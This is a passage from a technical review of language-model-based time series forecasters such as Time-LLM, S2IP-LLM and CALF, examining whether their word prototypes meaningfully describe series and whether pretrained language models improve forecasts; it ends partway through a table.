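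Sun and colleagues write that a stretch with an upward trend may end up very close to a word for decline, and they consider it irrelevant whether people can understand the match. When they looked up the nearest words for some stretches, most were adjectives and nouns related to sentiment. They speculate that the language model treats the classification of series as a kind of sentiment analysis, but a list of nearby words can't establish this.

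In *S2IP-LLM* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the system first splits the series into a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder. It joins the matching patches of the three parts and turns them into one vector. From GPT-2's 50,257 word embeddings it learns a small set of prototypes, which the paper calls semantic anchors, and selects those with the highest cosine similarity to the series. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. GPT-2 receives the selected anchors as a prefix in front of the series vectors, and the training objective includes the similarity:

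$$\text{loss} = \text{MSE} - \lambda \times (\text{total similarity to the selected anchors}).$$

Here λ sets the weight of the similarity term. Unlike Time-LLM's objective, this one rewards moving series vectors towards the anchors, which are vectors made from words. But the anchors are trained as well, so similarity can also increase because an anchor moves towards the series, and an anchor that began near "decline" can end up away from it.

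Pan and colleagues tested values of λ from 0 to 0.05 on ETTh2 and ETTm2. Raising λ slightly helped at first, but raising it further made the series vectors hard to distinguish and the forecasts worse. Adding anchors to the prefix also tended to improve the forecasts between 2 and 8 anchors, but using 16 or 32 made them clearly worse. Pulling the series vectors strongly towards language therefore makes it harder to keep the information that separates one series from another.

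The evidence for a meaningful alignment in S2IP-LLM is a set of two-dimensional plots. The series vectors are spread out on their own and form clear clusters once the system adds the selected anchors. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign of more informative vectors. Some of the clustering may come from the anchors alone, since they already form clusters without the series. The plots also have no word labels.

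Bogahawatte, Seneviratne and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Time Series Forecasting with LLMs via Nearest Neighbor Contrastive Learning*, keep the prototypes closer to actual words. Their prototypes start as random vectors. One part of the training objective is the average squared distance from each word embedding w_i to whichever prototype e_i* is nearest:

$$L_{\text{proto}} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} \lVert w_i - e_i^{*} \rVert^2,$$

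where V is the number of words in the vocabulary. On its own, this term would move each prototype to the average position of the words nearest to it. A contrastive term meanwhile draws the series and its nearest prototypes together, and those prototypes go into the prompt.

A list of neighbouring words is a more reasonable description of such a prototype than of one in Time-LLM, because this term pulled it towards them. But the term sums over words, not prototypes, so it has no effect on a prototype that isn't the nearest one to any word, and that prototype can drift far from the vocabulary. There are also far more words than prototypes, so a typical neighbourhood will contain many words, most of them unrelated to time series. Bogahawatte and colleagues acknowledge that their prototypes "may not make sense from a natural language perspective".

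### Principal components and a second branch

*CALF* (2024) replaces learned mixtures with principal components of GPT-2's word embeddings, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. These depend only on the vocabulary, so they are the same for every series the system learns to forecast. Cross-attention combines the components into vectors for a textual branch, while a parallel temporal branch processes the series and makes the forecast. According to *Deep Learning Network-Temporal Models For Traffic Prediction* (2026), training keeps the hidden states of the two branches close and changes the temporal branch through a small set of added parameters.

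*CALF* presents attention maps for ETTh1 and ETTh2 that compare time-related words such as "trend" and "seasonality" with general words such as "echo" and "key", and reports that the series align with the time-related words. Including unrelated words makes this a better comparison than showing only words that fit. But "trend" and "seasonality" suit almost every column of the ETT data, so a more demanding test would use words that fit only some stretches, such as "rising" and "falling". The words also belong to the textual branch, so they can help explain the forecast only to the extent that the temporal branch has come to work in the same way.

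*LLM-TPF* (Pan, Tan et al., 2025) combines principal components with periodic features of the series. A Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves, identifies the strongest periods, and a cross-attention layer links features of these periods to the components. In the paper's formula, this layer has no value matrix and averages the components directly. If no component is a weighted sum of the others, only one set of weights can then produce a given output, which removes one of the problems with Time-LLM's weights. The components still need labels. The paper states that a rise can be represented as "growth" or "expansion", but a principal component is a direction in the embedding space, not a word. Its sign is also arbitrary, so the end near "growth" could equally well be the negative one.

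### Anchor words chosen in advance

Zhao, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Enhancing Time Series Forecasting via Multi-Level Text Alignment with LLMs*, criticise the prototypes of earlier systems as arbitrary and hard to interpret. They split a series into trend, seasonal and remaining parts, and use ChatGPT to generate words that describe trends, such as "increase", "decrease" and "stable". The embeddings of these words serve as the prototypes for the trend. They found it difficult to define suitable words for the other two parts, so these still use learned mixtures of the vocabulary. The first six layers of GPT-2, kept frozen, process all three parts.

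| System | What the series is matched with | Does this change in training? | Does training reward closeness to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM (Jin and colleagues) | Mixtures of all word embeddings | Yes | No |
| TEST (Sun and colleagues) | Centres of word clusters | No | Yes |
| S2IP-LLM (Pan and colleagues) | Vectors derived from all word embeddings | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour method (Bogahawatte and colleagues) | Free vectors drawn towards words | Yes | Yes |
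| CALF | Principal components of the vocabulary | No | Indirectly, through the second branch |
| Anchor words (Zhao and colleagues) | Words for the trend, mixtures for the rest | Only the mixtures | No |

Anchor words remove the need to guess a label for the trend, because each anchor is the embedding of a known word. A short list also makes the weights easier to read, and if it has at most one more word than a head has coordinates, only one set of weights will normally produce a given output. Using anchor words may slightly reduce accuracy on some data. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the average MSE with anchor words was 0.424 on ETTh1 and 0.378 on ETTh2, against 0.420 and 0.364 for Time-LLM with the same six layers of GPT-2. They report large gains on other datasets.

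Knowing the anchor words does not show how the system uses them. The stated objective is again to minimise the squared error of the forecasts, and trained key and value matrices connect the anchors to the patches, so the shuffling argument applies here too. The system could forecast equally well if falling trends put their weight on "increase" and rising ones on "decrease". A manager who saw "increase: 0.8" beside the building's last patch would know that the embedding of "increase" had a weight of 0.8, but not whether the patch was rising.

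A designer could close this gap by adding a penalty whenever a falling patch puts much weight on "increase". Sun and colleagues point out that few kinds of series come with written descriptions of their segments, electrocardiograms being an exception, so there is little text to learn such matches from. Simple directions don't require written descriptions, because a program can tell from the readings whether a patch rises or falls, much as Time-LLM already does for the whole series when it writes its prompt. The penalty would tie the word to the shape of the patch, but finding out whether the language model uses the word when it forecasts would still require an intervention.

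## Whether prototype labels describe the series

Jin and colleagues based their reading of Time-LLM's prototypes on one case study. Sun, Qian and Tsang (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models*, inspected trained versions of Time-LLM and CALF more thoroughly. They looked for readable words at every stage, from the prototypes to the attention inside the language model, and tested whether forecasts got worse without the text. The inspection used ETTh1 and 100 prototypes. They ran Time-LLM on GPT-2 and on BERT, a text model in which each token can also draw on the tokens after it. This is not an exact replication, because Jin and colleagues built their system mainly on Llama-7B.

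### The nearest words

Sun, Qian and Tsang found the vocabulary token whose embedding is most similar to each trained prototype. They list the results for 25 of the prototypes in Time-LLM with GPT-2. "Education" is nearest to five, "and" to four and "advertising" to three. Others are nearest to "leaders", "artists" or "externalToEVA", which is not an English word. With BERT, seven of the 25 nearest tokens are vocabulary slots that stand for no word. CALF's principal components lie nearest to tokens such as "Jack", "iPads" and "mafia".

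Every prototype has a nearest token, however far away it is, so these lists are weak evidence on their own. Sun, Qian and Tsang therefore compared the prototypes with 80 words related to time series, such as "seasonality", "decline" and "steady", and 80 unrelated words, such as "book", "Tokyo" and "angry". The prototypes were not clearly more similar to either set. The sets are not fully distinct, since both contain "from" and "to", 25 of the related words are numbers, and the unrelated words include "first", "last" and "long". Testing whether the prototypes distinguish "rise" from "fall" would be more demanding. Still, if the prototypes summarised the language of time series, as Jin and colleagues concluded, some difference between the two sets should have been visible.

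The attention weights in Time-LLM again concentrated on a few prototypes. The prototype nearest to the word "the" had the highest weight for most patches. Even if "the" meant something here, a label that most patches share could not explain why the system forecasts a rise after one patch and a fall after another.

Only the mapped patches reach the language model, so they matter more than the prototypes. In Time-LLM with GPT-2, the tokens nearest to the mapped patches included "beetle", "Mania", "Module" and "StreamerBot". Many mapped patches were closer to "forecast" and "parameter" than to "new" and "big", as one would hope, but they were also much closer to "Emma" and "Amazon" than to "three" and "ten". In CALF, the series vectors were most similar to prepositions such as "on" and "by".

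Sun, Qian and Tsang also examined attention in GPT-2's last layer, where the patches could have drawn on the written prompt. The patches mostly attended to neighbouring patches and to the bracket that opens the prompt. That bracket is the first token, and tokens in GPT-2 can't attend to later ones, so its hidden state doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt and can't pass the prompt's description of the trend to the patches. An earlier layer might still have passed on the description by another path, which the last layer's attention weights would not show.

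### Groups of patches and the Semantic Matching Index

Even an odd nearest token could reliably indicate a particular shape. To check this, Sun, Qian and Tsang grouped patches by their nearest token. With GPT-2, the "Delivery" group contains eight patches, most of them alike, while "Module" and "StreamerBot" each cover two distinct shapes. With BERT, patches in the "like" group typically fall and then rise.

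They also propose a score for such sets, the Semantic Matching Index (SMI). It describes each patch by several statistical features, such as the average size of the step from one reading to the next. For the i-th set T_i, let μ_k(T_i) be the mean of feature k and σ_k(T_i) its standard deviation. The distances within and between n sets are

$$D_{\text{within}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\sigma_k(T_i), \qquad D_{\text{between}} = \sum_{i<j}\sum_{k}\left|\mu_k(T_i)-\mu_k(T_j)\right|,$$

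and the index is

$$\text{SMI} = 1-\exp\left(-b\,\frac{a\,D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{within}}}\right), \qquad a = 0.5,\ b = 0.1.$$

If the distance within the sets is zero, the index is 1 by definition. Suppose there is only one feature and six patches fall into three sets:

| Nearest token | Feature values | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| beetle | 29.5 and 30.5 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Mania | 39.5 and 40.5 | 40 | 0.5 |
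| Module | 49 and 51 | 50 | 1 |

The means differ by 10, 10 and 20, so the distance between sets is 40. The standard deviations add up to 2. The exponent is −0.1 × 0.5 × 40 / 2 = −1, and the index is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

The SMI measures how distinct the groups are, and its calculation does not use the words in the left-hand column. Replacing "beetle" with "rise" would leave the score at 0.63, even if the patches in that set were falling. Arbitrary labels can even get a perfect score of 1. If someone numbered the invented building's four patches from 1 to 4, every set would contain one patch and every standard deviation would be zero.

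The number of sets also affects the score, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of sets. For example, if sets overlap heavily, with an average standard deviation as large as the average distance between two means, three sets score 0.05 and 41 sets score 0.63.

This makes one of the paper's comparisons hard to interpret. Sun, Qian and Tsang also grouped patches by an ordered list of their nearest tokens. The index reached 1 with lists of four tokens for BERT, but only with lists of 11 for GPT-2, and they suggest that language models may differ in how well they understand time series. But longer lists split the patches into smaller sets, and the index has to reach 1 once no two patches share a list. BERT's score shows that four tokens are enough to tell its patches apart, which a list of four random codes could also do.

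### Forecasting without the text

If the system used the meaning of the text, removing the text should make its forecasts worse. Sun, Qian and Tsang trained Time-LLM with and without the written prompt and the prototypes. The table gives the MSE averaged over four horizons, from 96 to 720 steps. "Llama 2" here means its first eight layers.

| Text in the system | GPT-2, ETTh1 | Llama 2, ETTh1 | GPT-2, ETTm2 | Llama 2, ETTm2 |
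|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.419 | 0.442 | 0.262 | 0.282 |
| Prompt only | 0.433 | 0.436 | 0.263 | 0.281 |
| Prototypes only | 0.441 | 0.430 | 0.272 | 0.265 |
| Both | 0.448 | 0.434 | 0.268 | 0.268 |

On these two datasets, text made GPT-2's forecasts worse and Llama 2's better. On ETTm1, however, adding both kinds of text lowered GPT-2's error slightly, from 0.359 to 0.355, and raised Llama 2's from 0.362 to 0.368. BERT benefited most often. Across 16 combinations of dataset and horizon, the full system had the lowest MSE in eight and the version without text in one. But with only a tenth of the training data, GPT-2's error on ETTh1 was 0.632 without text and 0.746 with both kinds of text.

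A more specific test changes which words serve as prototypes. Sun, Qian and Tsang compared several ways of choosing 100 prototypes, including words related to time series and tokens picked at random. Averaging their results over the four horizons gives these errors with GPT-2:

| Dataset | Words related to time series | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.452 | 0.482 |
| ETTh2 | 0.372 | 0.369 |
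| ETTm1 | 0.363 | 0.360 |
| ETTm2 | 0.266 | 0.261 |

The related words did better on ETTh1, but the random tokens did slightly better on the other three datasets. Principal components of the vocabulary, which don't obviously correspond to words, gave the best results overall.

### Replacing the words at random

Sun, Qian and Tsang also randomly replaced a growing share of the word embeddings from which Time-LLM builds its prototypes. On ETTh1 the average MSE changed as follows:

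| Share replaced | 0% | 10% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.448 | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.450 |
| Llama 2 | 0.431 | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.441 | 0.463 |

Replacing every word left GPT-2's average error almost unchanged and raised Llama 2's by 0.032, or about 7%. Neither model's error rose steadily as more words were replaced. Llama 2 forecast about as well with 70% of the words replaced as with 10%.

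Full replacement also had opposite effects at different horizons, which the averages obscure. With GPT-2, it made the forecasts worse at the three shortest horizons but lowered the error at 720 steps from 0.554 to 0.515. With Llama 2, it slightly improved the forecasts at the two shortest horizons but raised the error at 336 steps from 0.423 to 0.508. Some of this is probably variation between training runs, since the unaltered Llama 2 system's average error on ETTh1 is 0.431, 0.434 or 0.440 in different tables of the paper. GPT-2's increase of 0.002 is well within that range. Llama 2's increase is not, but without repeated runs it is hard to say how much of it comes from the words.

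Even a reliable increase in error when random vectors replace the word embeddings would not show that the system used the words' meanings. Training can compensate for shuffled word embeddings just as it can for shuffled prototypes, so the error can't depend on which word belongs to which vector. But random replacement also destroys the arrangement of the vectors, such as their lengths and the distances between them. If Llama 2 really forecasts better with the original embeddings, this arrangement may be the reason.

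That argument assumes that the trained layers can adapt to the new vectors. The small changes in error suggest that the system was trained after the vectors were replaced, but the paper doesn't describe the order. If the system had been trained beforehand, the same small changes would mean that it hardly used the prototypes.

Replacing the written prompt gave similarly uneven results. When all of the prompt's embeddings were replaced, GPT-2's error on ETTh1 rose from 0.448 to 0.466. Llama 2's error barely changed, from 0.440 to 0.441, although replacing only 70% of the embeddings had raised it to 0.471.

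### Pseudo-alignment

Zheng, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis*, compare all the series vectors with all the word vectors instead of looking up individual words. They start from an inequality about what a language model f does with word vectors s and mapped series vectors t*:

$$\left|E[f(s)]-E[f(t^{*})]\right| \le K\,W_1(s,t^{*}).$$

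The left-hand side is the difference between the model's average outputs for the two groups. Moving an input by a distance of 1 changes the output by at most K. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the series vectors would have to move to match the word vectors.

Two groups can have the same centre and still be far apart by this measure. Suppose each vector has a single coordinate, with the words at 0 and 10 and the series vectors at 4 and 6. Both averages are 5, but each series vector must move 4 to reach a word, so W₁ = 4. Zheng, Yue and colleagues call this kind of match pseudo-alignment. The average of the series vectors moves to that of the words, but the two groups are still arranged differently internally.

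Researchers compared the vectors for series and words in GPT4TS, Time-LLM, S2IP-LLM and CALF. In GPT4TS on ETTh1, the average value of each coordinate was similar for series and words after the vectors had passed through GPT-2. Two-dimensional plots showed that the series vectors moved towards the centre of the word vectors but did not take on their arrangement. The researchers report the same for Time-LLM and S2IP-LLM. When they gave GPT-2 random weights, the series vectors no longer moved towards the word vectors, but their internal arrangement looked much as it had with pretrained weights. They conclude that this arrangement comes from the series and depends little on language. In CALF, which retrains more of the language model, the series vectors shifted but also kept their overall structure.

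The inequality gives only an upper limit on the difference between the model's average outputs. A small Wasserstein distance therefore guarantees that those averages are similar, but not that the forecasts are accurate, and a large distance doesn't rule out good forecasts. A more basic problem for labels is that the distance compares two groups without checking whether each patch is matched to the right label. For example, if "down" is at 0 and "up" is at 10, and a rising patch is mapped to 0 and a falling one to 10, the Wasserstein distance is zero even though both labels are wrong.

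Conversely, patches could have correct labels without matching the distribution of language. Most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to an electricity series, so its rising patches could lie near "rise" while none lay near "beetle". Zheng, Yue and colleagues note that complete alignment may harm forecasts, because language is poorly suited to describing relations in time. Pseudo-alignment is therefore a good reason to distrust claims that a series has been translated into language, but it doesn't show whether any particular label is correct.

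### What the plots can establish

The plots use UMAP, which links each vector to its nearest neighbours, ten in this case, and then looks for a flat layout that keeps neighbours together. GPT-2's hidden states have 768 coordinates, so a flat layout is bound to lose some of their arrangement. Even four points that are all the same distance apart can't be drawn on a page without changing some of the distances.

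UMAP prioritises close neighbours, so cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters may differ from those in the original space. Separate groups of series and words in a plot suggest that few patches have words among their closest neighbours, but they don't show how far away the words are. Whether two clusters have the "same structure" is also judged by eye.

The claim that the centre moves is better supported than the claim that the structure stays the same, because Zheng, Yue and colleagues also compared the averages coordinate by coordinate. An estimate of the Wasserstein distance in all 768 dimensions, or a count of the words among each patch's nearest neighbours, would be better evidence about the structure. Checking a label would require knowing which words those are and what the patch looks like.

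### Why everything comes to resemble every word

*Lifting Manifolds to Mitigate Pseudo-Alignment in LLM4TS* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, attributes pseudo-alignment partly to the cone effect, in which a language model's layers turn all hidden states towards a similar direction. In GPT4TS, the cosine similarity between series and word vectors was mostly between −0.1 and 0.1 before they passed through GPT-2 and above 0.9 afterwards.

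A similarity of 0.9 sounds like a close match, but a shared average is enough to produce it. Take a word vector (3, 1, 0) and a patch vector (3, 0, 1). They agree only in the first coordinate, which we can suppose is the same for every vector in that layer. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{3\times 3}{\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{10}} = 0.9.$$

Subtracting the shared part, (3, 0, 0), from the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine similarity is zero. Before labeling a late hidden state "increase" because of a high cosine similarity, researchers should subtract the average and then check whether "decrease" scores just as high.

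Series vectors also vary in few directions, which is the other part of the explanation. Zheng, Xu and colleagues needed 21 principal components to describe their series vectors well, compared with 712 for GPT-2's word embeddings. They argue that such simple vectors carry little individual information to offset the shared direction. Each patch in their experiment contained only 16 readings, so part of the difference is due to the size of the input.

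Their remedy, TimeSUP, combines each patch with its most relevant text prototypes before passing it to GPT-2, and raises the number of components to 224. They report that it improves forecasts, including when added to four existing systems. The earlier paper described good alignment as a coherent arrangement of series and language, whereas they want the two to stay distinct while their vectors remain highly similar. Neither standard requires a rising patch to lie near a word that means rising.

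### The case for the labels

Some of the criticism is too strict, because a prototype label can be useful even if its English meaning doesn't describe the series. If every patch near "like" fell and then rose, a building manager could learn to read "like" as the name for a dip followed by a recovery. This would work only if the pattern also held for new patches, and it would fail for labels such as "Module" that cover two different shapes.

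Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, dispute the negative findings more broadly. They argue that earlier studies relied on small datasets and often used only the first layers of a language model, as the Llama 2 experiments above did. They trained systems based on the full GPT-2 on 55 datasets and compared two ways of connecting it to a series. The first uses cross-attention to combine the series with principal components of the word embeddings, then passes the result to a frozen GPT-2. The second skips this step and trains GPT-2 itself. The first method had lower errors in more than 90% of tasks.

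This suggests that vectors derived from words can work well as input to a frozen language model. But the compared models also differ in whether GPT-2 is trained, so the gap in accuracy may not come from the word embeddings alone. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the labels describe the series.

Anchor words are better evidence that labels describe the series, because Zhao and colleagues chose them for their meaning. In a case study on ETTm1, Zhao and colleagues found that patches with an upward trend had high weights on "rise", "increase", "climb", "grow" and "expand". When they used unrelated words instead, none had a distinctly high weight. The five matches amount to little more than one, however, because synonyms tend to have similar embeddings, and the key matrix will then give them similar scores. The case study also describes only the upward patches.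 The evidence would be stronger if "decrease" had reliably received high weights for downward patches.

They also measured how the choice of words affects the forecasts. These are their errors on ETTm1 for a horizon of 96 steps:

| What the system matches with text | MSE, all training data | MSE, 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts, with the chosen anchor words | 0.117 | 0.360 |
| All three parts, with synonyms added to the anchors | 0.119 | 0.366 |
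| All three parts, with unrelated words as anchors | 0.134 | 0.424 |
| Only the seasonal part, which has no anchor words | 0.127 | 0.367 |
| Nothing | 0.262 | 0.571 |

With unrelated words, the system keeps 88% of its improvement over no matching. Most of that improvement does not depend on anchor words, since matching only the seasonal part with its learned prototypes already lowers the error to 0.127. The more relevant result is that the chosen words do better than the unrelated ones, and by a wider margin when training data are scarce, as one would expect if their embeddings were useful.

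These figures need replication before anyone relies on them heavily. The system's average MSE on ETTm1 is 0.251, while the next-best method in the comparison has 0.343. On ETTh1, the system is slightly worse than Time-LLM. The two datasets are closely related, so such a large advantage on only one of them needs an explanation.

### Whether the forecast uses the word

Even if every rising patch gave "increase" a weight of 1, GPT-2 would still receive only a transformed version of that word's embedding, which might not be close to the original.

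One could test whether the weights affect the forecast by moving a rising patch's weight from "increase" to "decrease" in a trained system. If the forecast then turned downward, the weights would matter. Swapping the positions of the two words in the list would not test this, because attention sums the contributions regardless of order and the output would stay the same. Repeating the experiment with unrelated anchor words would show whether the words' English meanings matter, since moving the weight from "river" to "angry" might turn the forecast just as well.

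Isolating the language model's contribution would require a system that passes the anchor embeddings to GPT-2 unchanged. A researcher could train one version that labels rising patches "increase" and falling patches "decrease", and another with the two words swapped. Both would give GPT-2 the same two vectors and distinguish rising from falling patches equally well. If the correctly labelled version forecast better over many training runs, that would be evidence that GPT-2 uses something it learned about these words from text. If the errors were equal, that would mean the label describes the patch correctly but doesn't explain how GPT-2 helps to forecast what follows it.

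## Whether the pretrained language model contributes to the forecast

Jin and colleagues conclude from Time-LLM's low errors that forecasting can be treated as another "language" task. Researchers can test this without interpreting any prototype or hidden state, by removing the language model, training the remaining parts and comparing the errors. If the errors are equal, knowledge learned from text isn't needed to account for the accuracy, and an explanation such as "the model recognises the evening decline of an office building" loses its main support.

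Two systems can have equal errors but compute their forecasts differently. Suppose one system copies the value from 24 hours earlier and another has learned an average daily profile. If a load repeats exactly every day, both make no errors, but they would react differently to one unusual day. In Time-LLM, the patches can affect the forecast only through Llama, so disconnecting Llama from the finished system would ruin the forecast. Retraining the system without Llama lets the other layers learn to forecast without it. The experiment therefore measures whether a system needs a language model to be accurate. Even if it doesn't, a particular forecast from the original system may depend on Llama's hidden states.

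### Removing the language model

*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) compares Time-LLM, CALF and GPT4TS (which it calls OneFitsAll) with three reduced versions of each. One removes the language model and passes the input vectors straight to the output layer. The other two replace the language model with a single attention layer or a single transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP). These replacements start from random weights and are trained with the rest of the system.

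The table gives the MSE for Time-LLM on six of the 13 datasets, averaged over the forecast horizons. The last column gives the MSE values that Jin and colleagues originally published.

| Dataset | With Llama | Nothing in its place | One attention layer | One transformer block | Time-LLM as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.422 | 0.429 | 0.408 |
| ETTm2 | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.250 |
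| Weather | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.225 |
| Traffic | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 0.387 |
| Electricity | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| Covid deaths | 0.189 | 0.198 | 0.086 | 0.079 | – |

With 13 datasets and two error measures, there are 26 comparisons for each system. At least one reduced version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and GPT4TS in 19. Many of these losses would be expected by chance, because each system is compared with the best of three reduced versions. If all four versions were equally good, a reduced version would come first about three quarters of the time, or in 19.5 of 26 cases. The result for GPT4TS matches what chance would produce and the result for CALF is close to it, while Time-LLM does clearly worse.

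A fairer count compares each system only with the version that has the language model removed and nothing put in its place. Time-LLM had a higher MSE than that version on eight datasets, a lower MSE on four and the same on one. CALF's MSE was higher on eight and lower on five, and GPT4TS's was higher on six, lower on six and the same on one. Most of the differences were small, and on ETTh1, where GPT4TS did better, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped substantially. So the language model didn't usually make these systems much worse, but it gave them no consistent advantage.

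The language model made all three methods much slower to train. On the Weather data, with a horizon of 96 steps, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes (about 50 hours) to train, while its reduced versions took about two minutes. GPT4TS took 152 minutes and its reduced versions 16 to 24, while CALF took 12 minutes and its reduced versions about two.

### Random weights in place of pretrained ones

Removing a language model removes both what it learned from text and a large network that might be useful even without that learning. To test the two effects separately, researchers can keep the network but replace its weights with random ones.

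Tan and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps CALF, which is built on GPT-2, using eight datasets. Across 16 comparisons, a randomly initialised GPT-2 that they trained from scratch had the lowest error eight times, against three for the original CALF. But the original trains only a small set of added parameters, so the two versions differ in how many parameters are trained as well as in their initial weights. A cleaner comparison keeps GPT-2 frozen in both versions, with pretrained weights in one and random weights in the other. The pretrained version had a lower MSE on seven of the eight datasets, by at most about 3%. Pretraining may therefore make a very small contribution to CALF's accuracy.

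Zheng and colleagues, who described pseudo-alignment, ran similar tests on GPT4TS, Time-LLM, CALF and S2IP-LLM with eight datasets. In the version with random weights, they trained only the normalisation layers, which rescale hidden states. For Time-LLM, random weights gave a lower MSE than pretrained ones on five of the eight datasets, although the researchers report all eight in their text. Across the four systems, random weights did better in 16 of 32 comparisons and pretrained weights in 15, with one tie.

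Replacing the language model with a single linear layer lowered the MSE in 23 of 32 comparisons. Time-LLM has 6,658 million parameters with Llama and about 93 million with the linear layer.

The even score for random weights hides some large differences in both directions. These are the errors in two of the cases:

| Version | GPT4TS on ETTh1 | S2IP-LLM on Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
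| GPT-2 with random weights | 0.508 | 0.402 |
| One linear layer | 0.432 | 0.489 |
| Nothing | 0.431 | 0.490 |

On ETTh1, the system forecasts as well without GPT-2 as with it, even though replacing the pretrained weights with random ones raises the error by 17%. The error rises because mostly frozen random layers scramble the input, while the pretrained layers do less harm. A comparison with random weights therefore needs a third version without the network. On Traffic, GPT-2 clearly helps S2IP-LLM, but it helps equally with random weights, so the benefit can't come from what GPT-2 learned from text.

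### Sensitivity to order and correlated errors

Both teams also tested whether a language model helps a system process sequences. Tan and colleagues shuffled the input readings. If Llama helped Time-LLM use their order, shuffling should increase its error more than that of the reduced versions without Llama. On ETTh1, the error rose by 52% with Llama and by 50–56% without it. On a small dataset of weekly influenza figures, it rose by 99% with Llama and by 73–77% without, so their conclusion that systems with language models are no more sensitive to shuffling doesn't hold for every dataset. A system can also be sensitive to order without any language model, because its output layer has separate weights for each position.

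Zheng and colleagues examined the forecast errors instead. Their reasoning is that a model that has captured the relations in time should leave errors with no pattern. With e_t as the error at step t, the Durbin–Watson statistic over L steps is

$$D = \frac{(e_2-e_1)^2+(e_3-e_2)^2+\dots+(e_L-e_{L-1})^2}{e_1^2+e_2^2+\dots+e_L^2} \approx 2(1-r),$$

where r is the correlation between neighbouring errors. The approximation follows from multiplying out the square, which gives the sum of squared errors twice, minus twice the sum of the products e_t e_{t−1}. Unrelated errors give a value near 2, and errors that persist from step to step give a value near 0.

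For the invented building, a forecast of 34, 32, 30 and 29 is too high by 2, 2, 2 and 1, so D is 1/13, or 0.08. The earlier forecast of 33, 30, 29 and 26 has errors of 1, 0, 1 and −2, so its D is 11/6, or 1.83.

For GPT4TS on ETTh1, Zheng and colleagues report a Durbin-Watson statistic of 0.321 with GPT-2, 0.338 with a linear layer in its place, and 0.333 with GPT-2 simply removed. They take the lowest value as evidence that GPT-2 captures time relations less well. But all three values are close together and far from 2, which would indicate no autocorrelation in the residuals. They correspond to autocorrelations of about 0.84, 0.83 and 0.83. On the influenza data, the values are 0.127, 0.170 and 0.167, which are also close together and even further from 2.

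A value of 2 is also the wrong target for long forecasts. Independent errors are reasonable to expect from forecasts made one step ahead, because the forecaster sees each error before making the next forecast. In a 96-step forecast, however, an unexpected event at step 5 can affect the errors at every later step. If a series moves up or down at random from its last value, the best possible forecast repeats the last known value, and its errors accumulate. Over 96 steps, the expected numerator of D is 95 times the variance of one move and the expected denominator is 4,656 times that variance, so D would be about 0.02. Even the best possible forecast would fail the test, so the small differences between the three versions are weak evidence about GPT-2.

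### Whether the comparisons were fair

Neither team fully recovered Time-LLM's published accuracy. Zheng and colleagues cut the number of examples per training step from 24 to 6 because of limited memory, and their average MSE on ETTm1 was 0.361, compared with 0.329 in the original paper. The published errors are lower than those of every version Zheng and colleagues tested on all seven datasets with published results, and lower than those of all Tan and colleagues' reduced versions on six of eight datasets. The ablations may therefore have compared a badly tuned system with simple ones that need less tuning. But comparing the published numbers with the reduced versions would unfairly favor Time-LLM, because those versions inherited their settings from a system built around Llama. A fair test would require tuning the full and reduced versions equally thoroughly and repeating the runs.

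Some ablations also changed more than the language model. When Tan and colleagues removed Llama from Time-LLM without replacing it, the remaining model had only 0.2 million parameters. The matrix that builds the prototypes has 32 million entries, so they apparently removed the mapping onto prototypes too. This strengthens the finding that a system can forecast well without text, but it makes the forecast errors less useful for judging what Llama alone contributes.

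Tan and colleagues also compared systems with and without their language models on small training sets, where knowledge from text might matter more. With a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM had a lower MSE than the version without Llama on four of seven datasets and a higher one on two. However, they copied Time-LLM's errors from its original paper, which favours Llama for the reason given above. CALF's few-shot errors don't have that advantage, and removing GPT-2 lowered the error in 12 of 14 cases.

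The remaining objection is that the benchmarks leave a language model little room to improve the forecast. ETT, Weather and Traffic have strong, regular cycles, and a linear layer already forecasts them well. The model is also trained separately on each benchmark, so the results don't show whether pretraining helps it forecast unfamiliar series.

### More data and unfamiliar series

Qiu and colleagues designed their study to address that objection, using a collection of datasets with more than 8 billion observations in total. They tested on held-out parts of ten of the 55 training datasets and on seven datasets not used in training. For each of their two designs, one that freezes GPT-2 and one that trains it, they compared versions with pretrained weights, with random weights and without GPT-2.

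Pretrained weights gave the lowest MSE on 12 of the 17 test datasets in each design, a much better result than in the smaller studies. But the design with a frozen GPT-2 still did better without GPT-2 on ETTh1, ETTm1, Traffic and electricity consumption, so the new results don't overturn the earlier ones on the datasets they share.

In the design that kept GPT-2 frozen, using random weights gave worse forecasts than leaving GPT-2 out on 15 of the 17 datasets. In the design that trained GPT-2, starting from random weights gave better forecasts than leaving it out, also on 15 of 17. A large network evidently helps once there is enough data to train it, and this part of the gain does not come from pretraining on language.

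Qiu and colleagues also ran the pretrained systems without the written prompt. Averaging their reported MSE over the datasets gives the following:

| Version | Frozen, familiar datasets | Frozen, new datasets | Trained, familiar datasets | Trained, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
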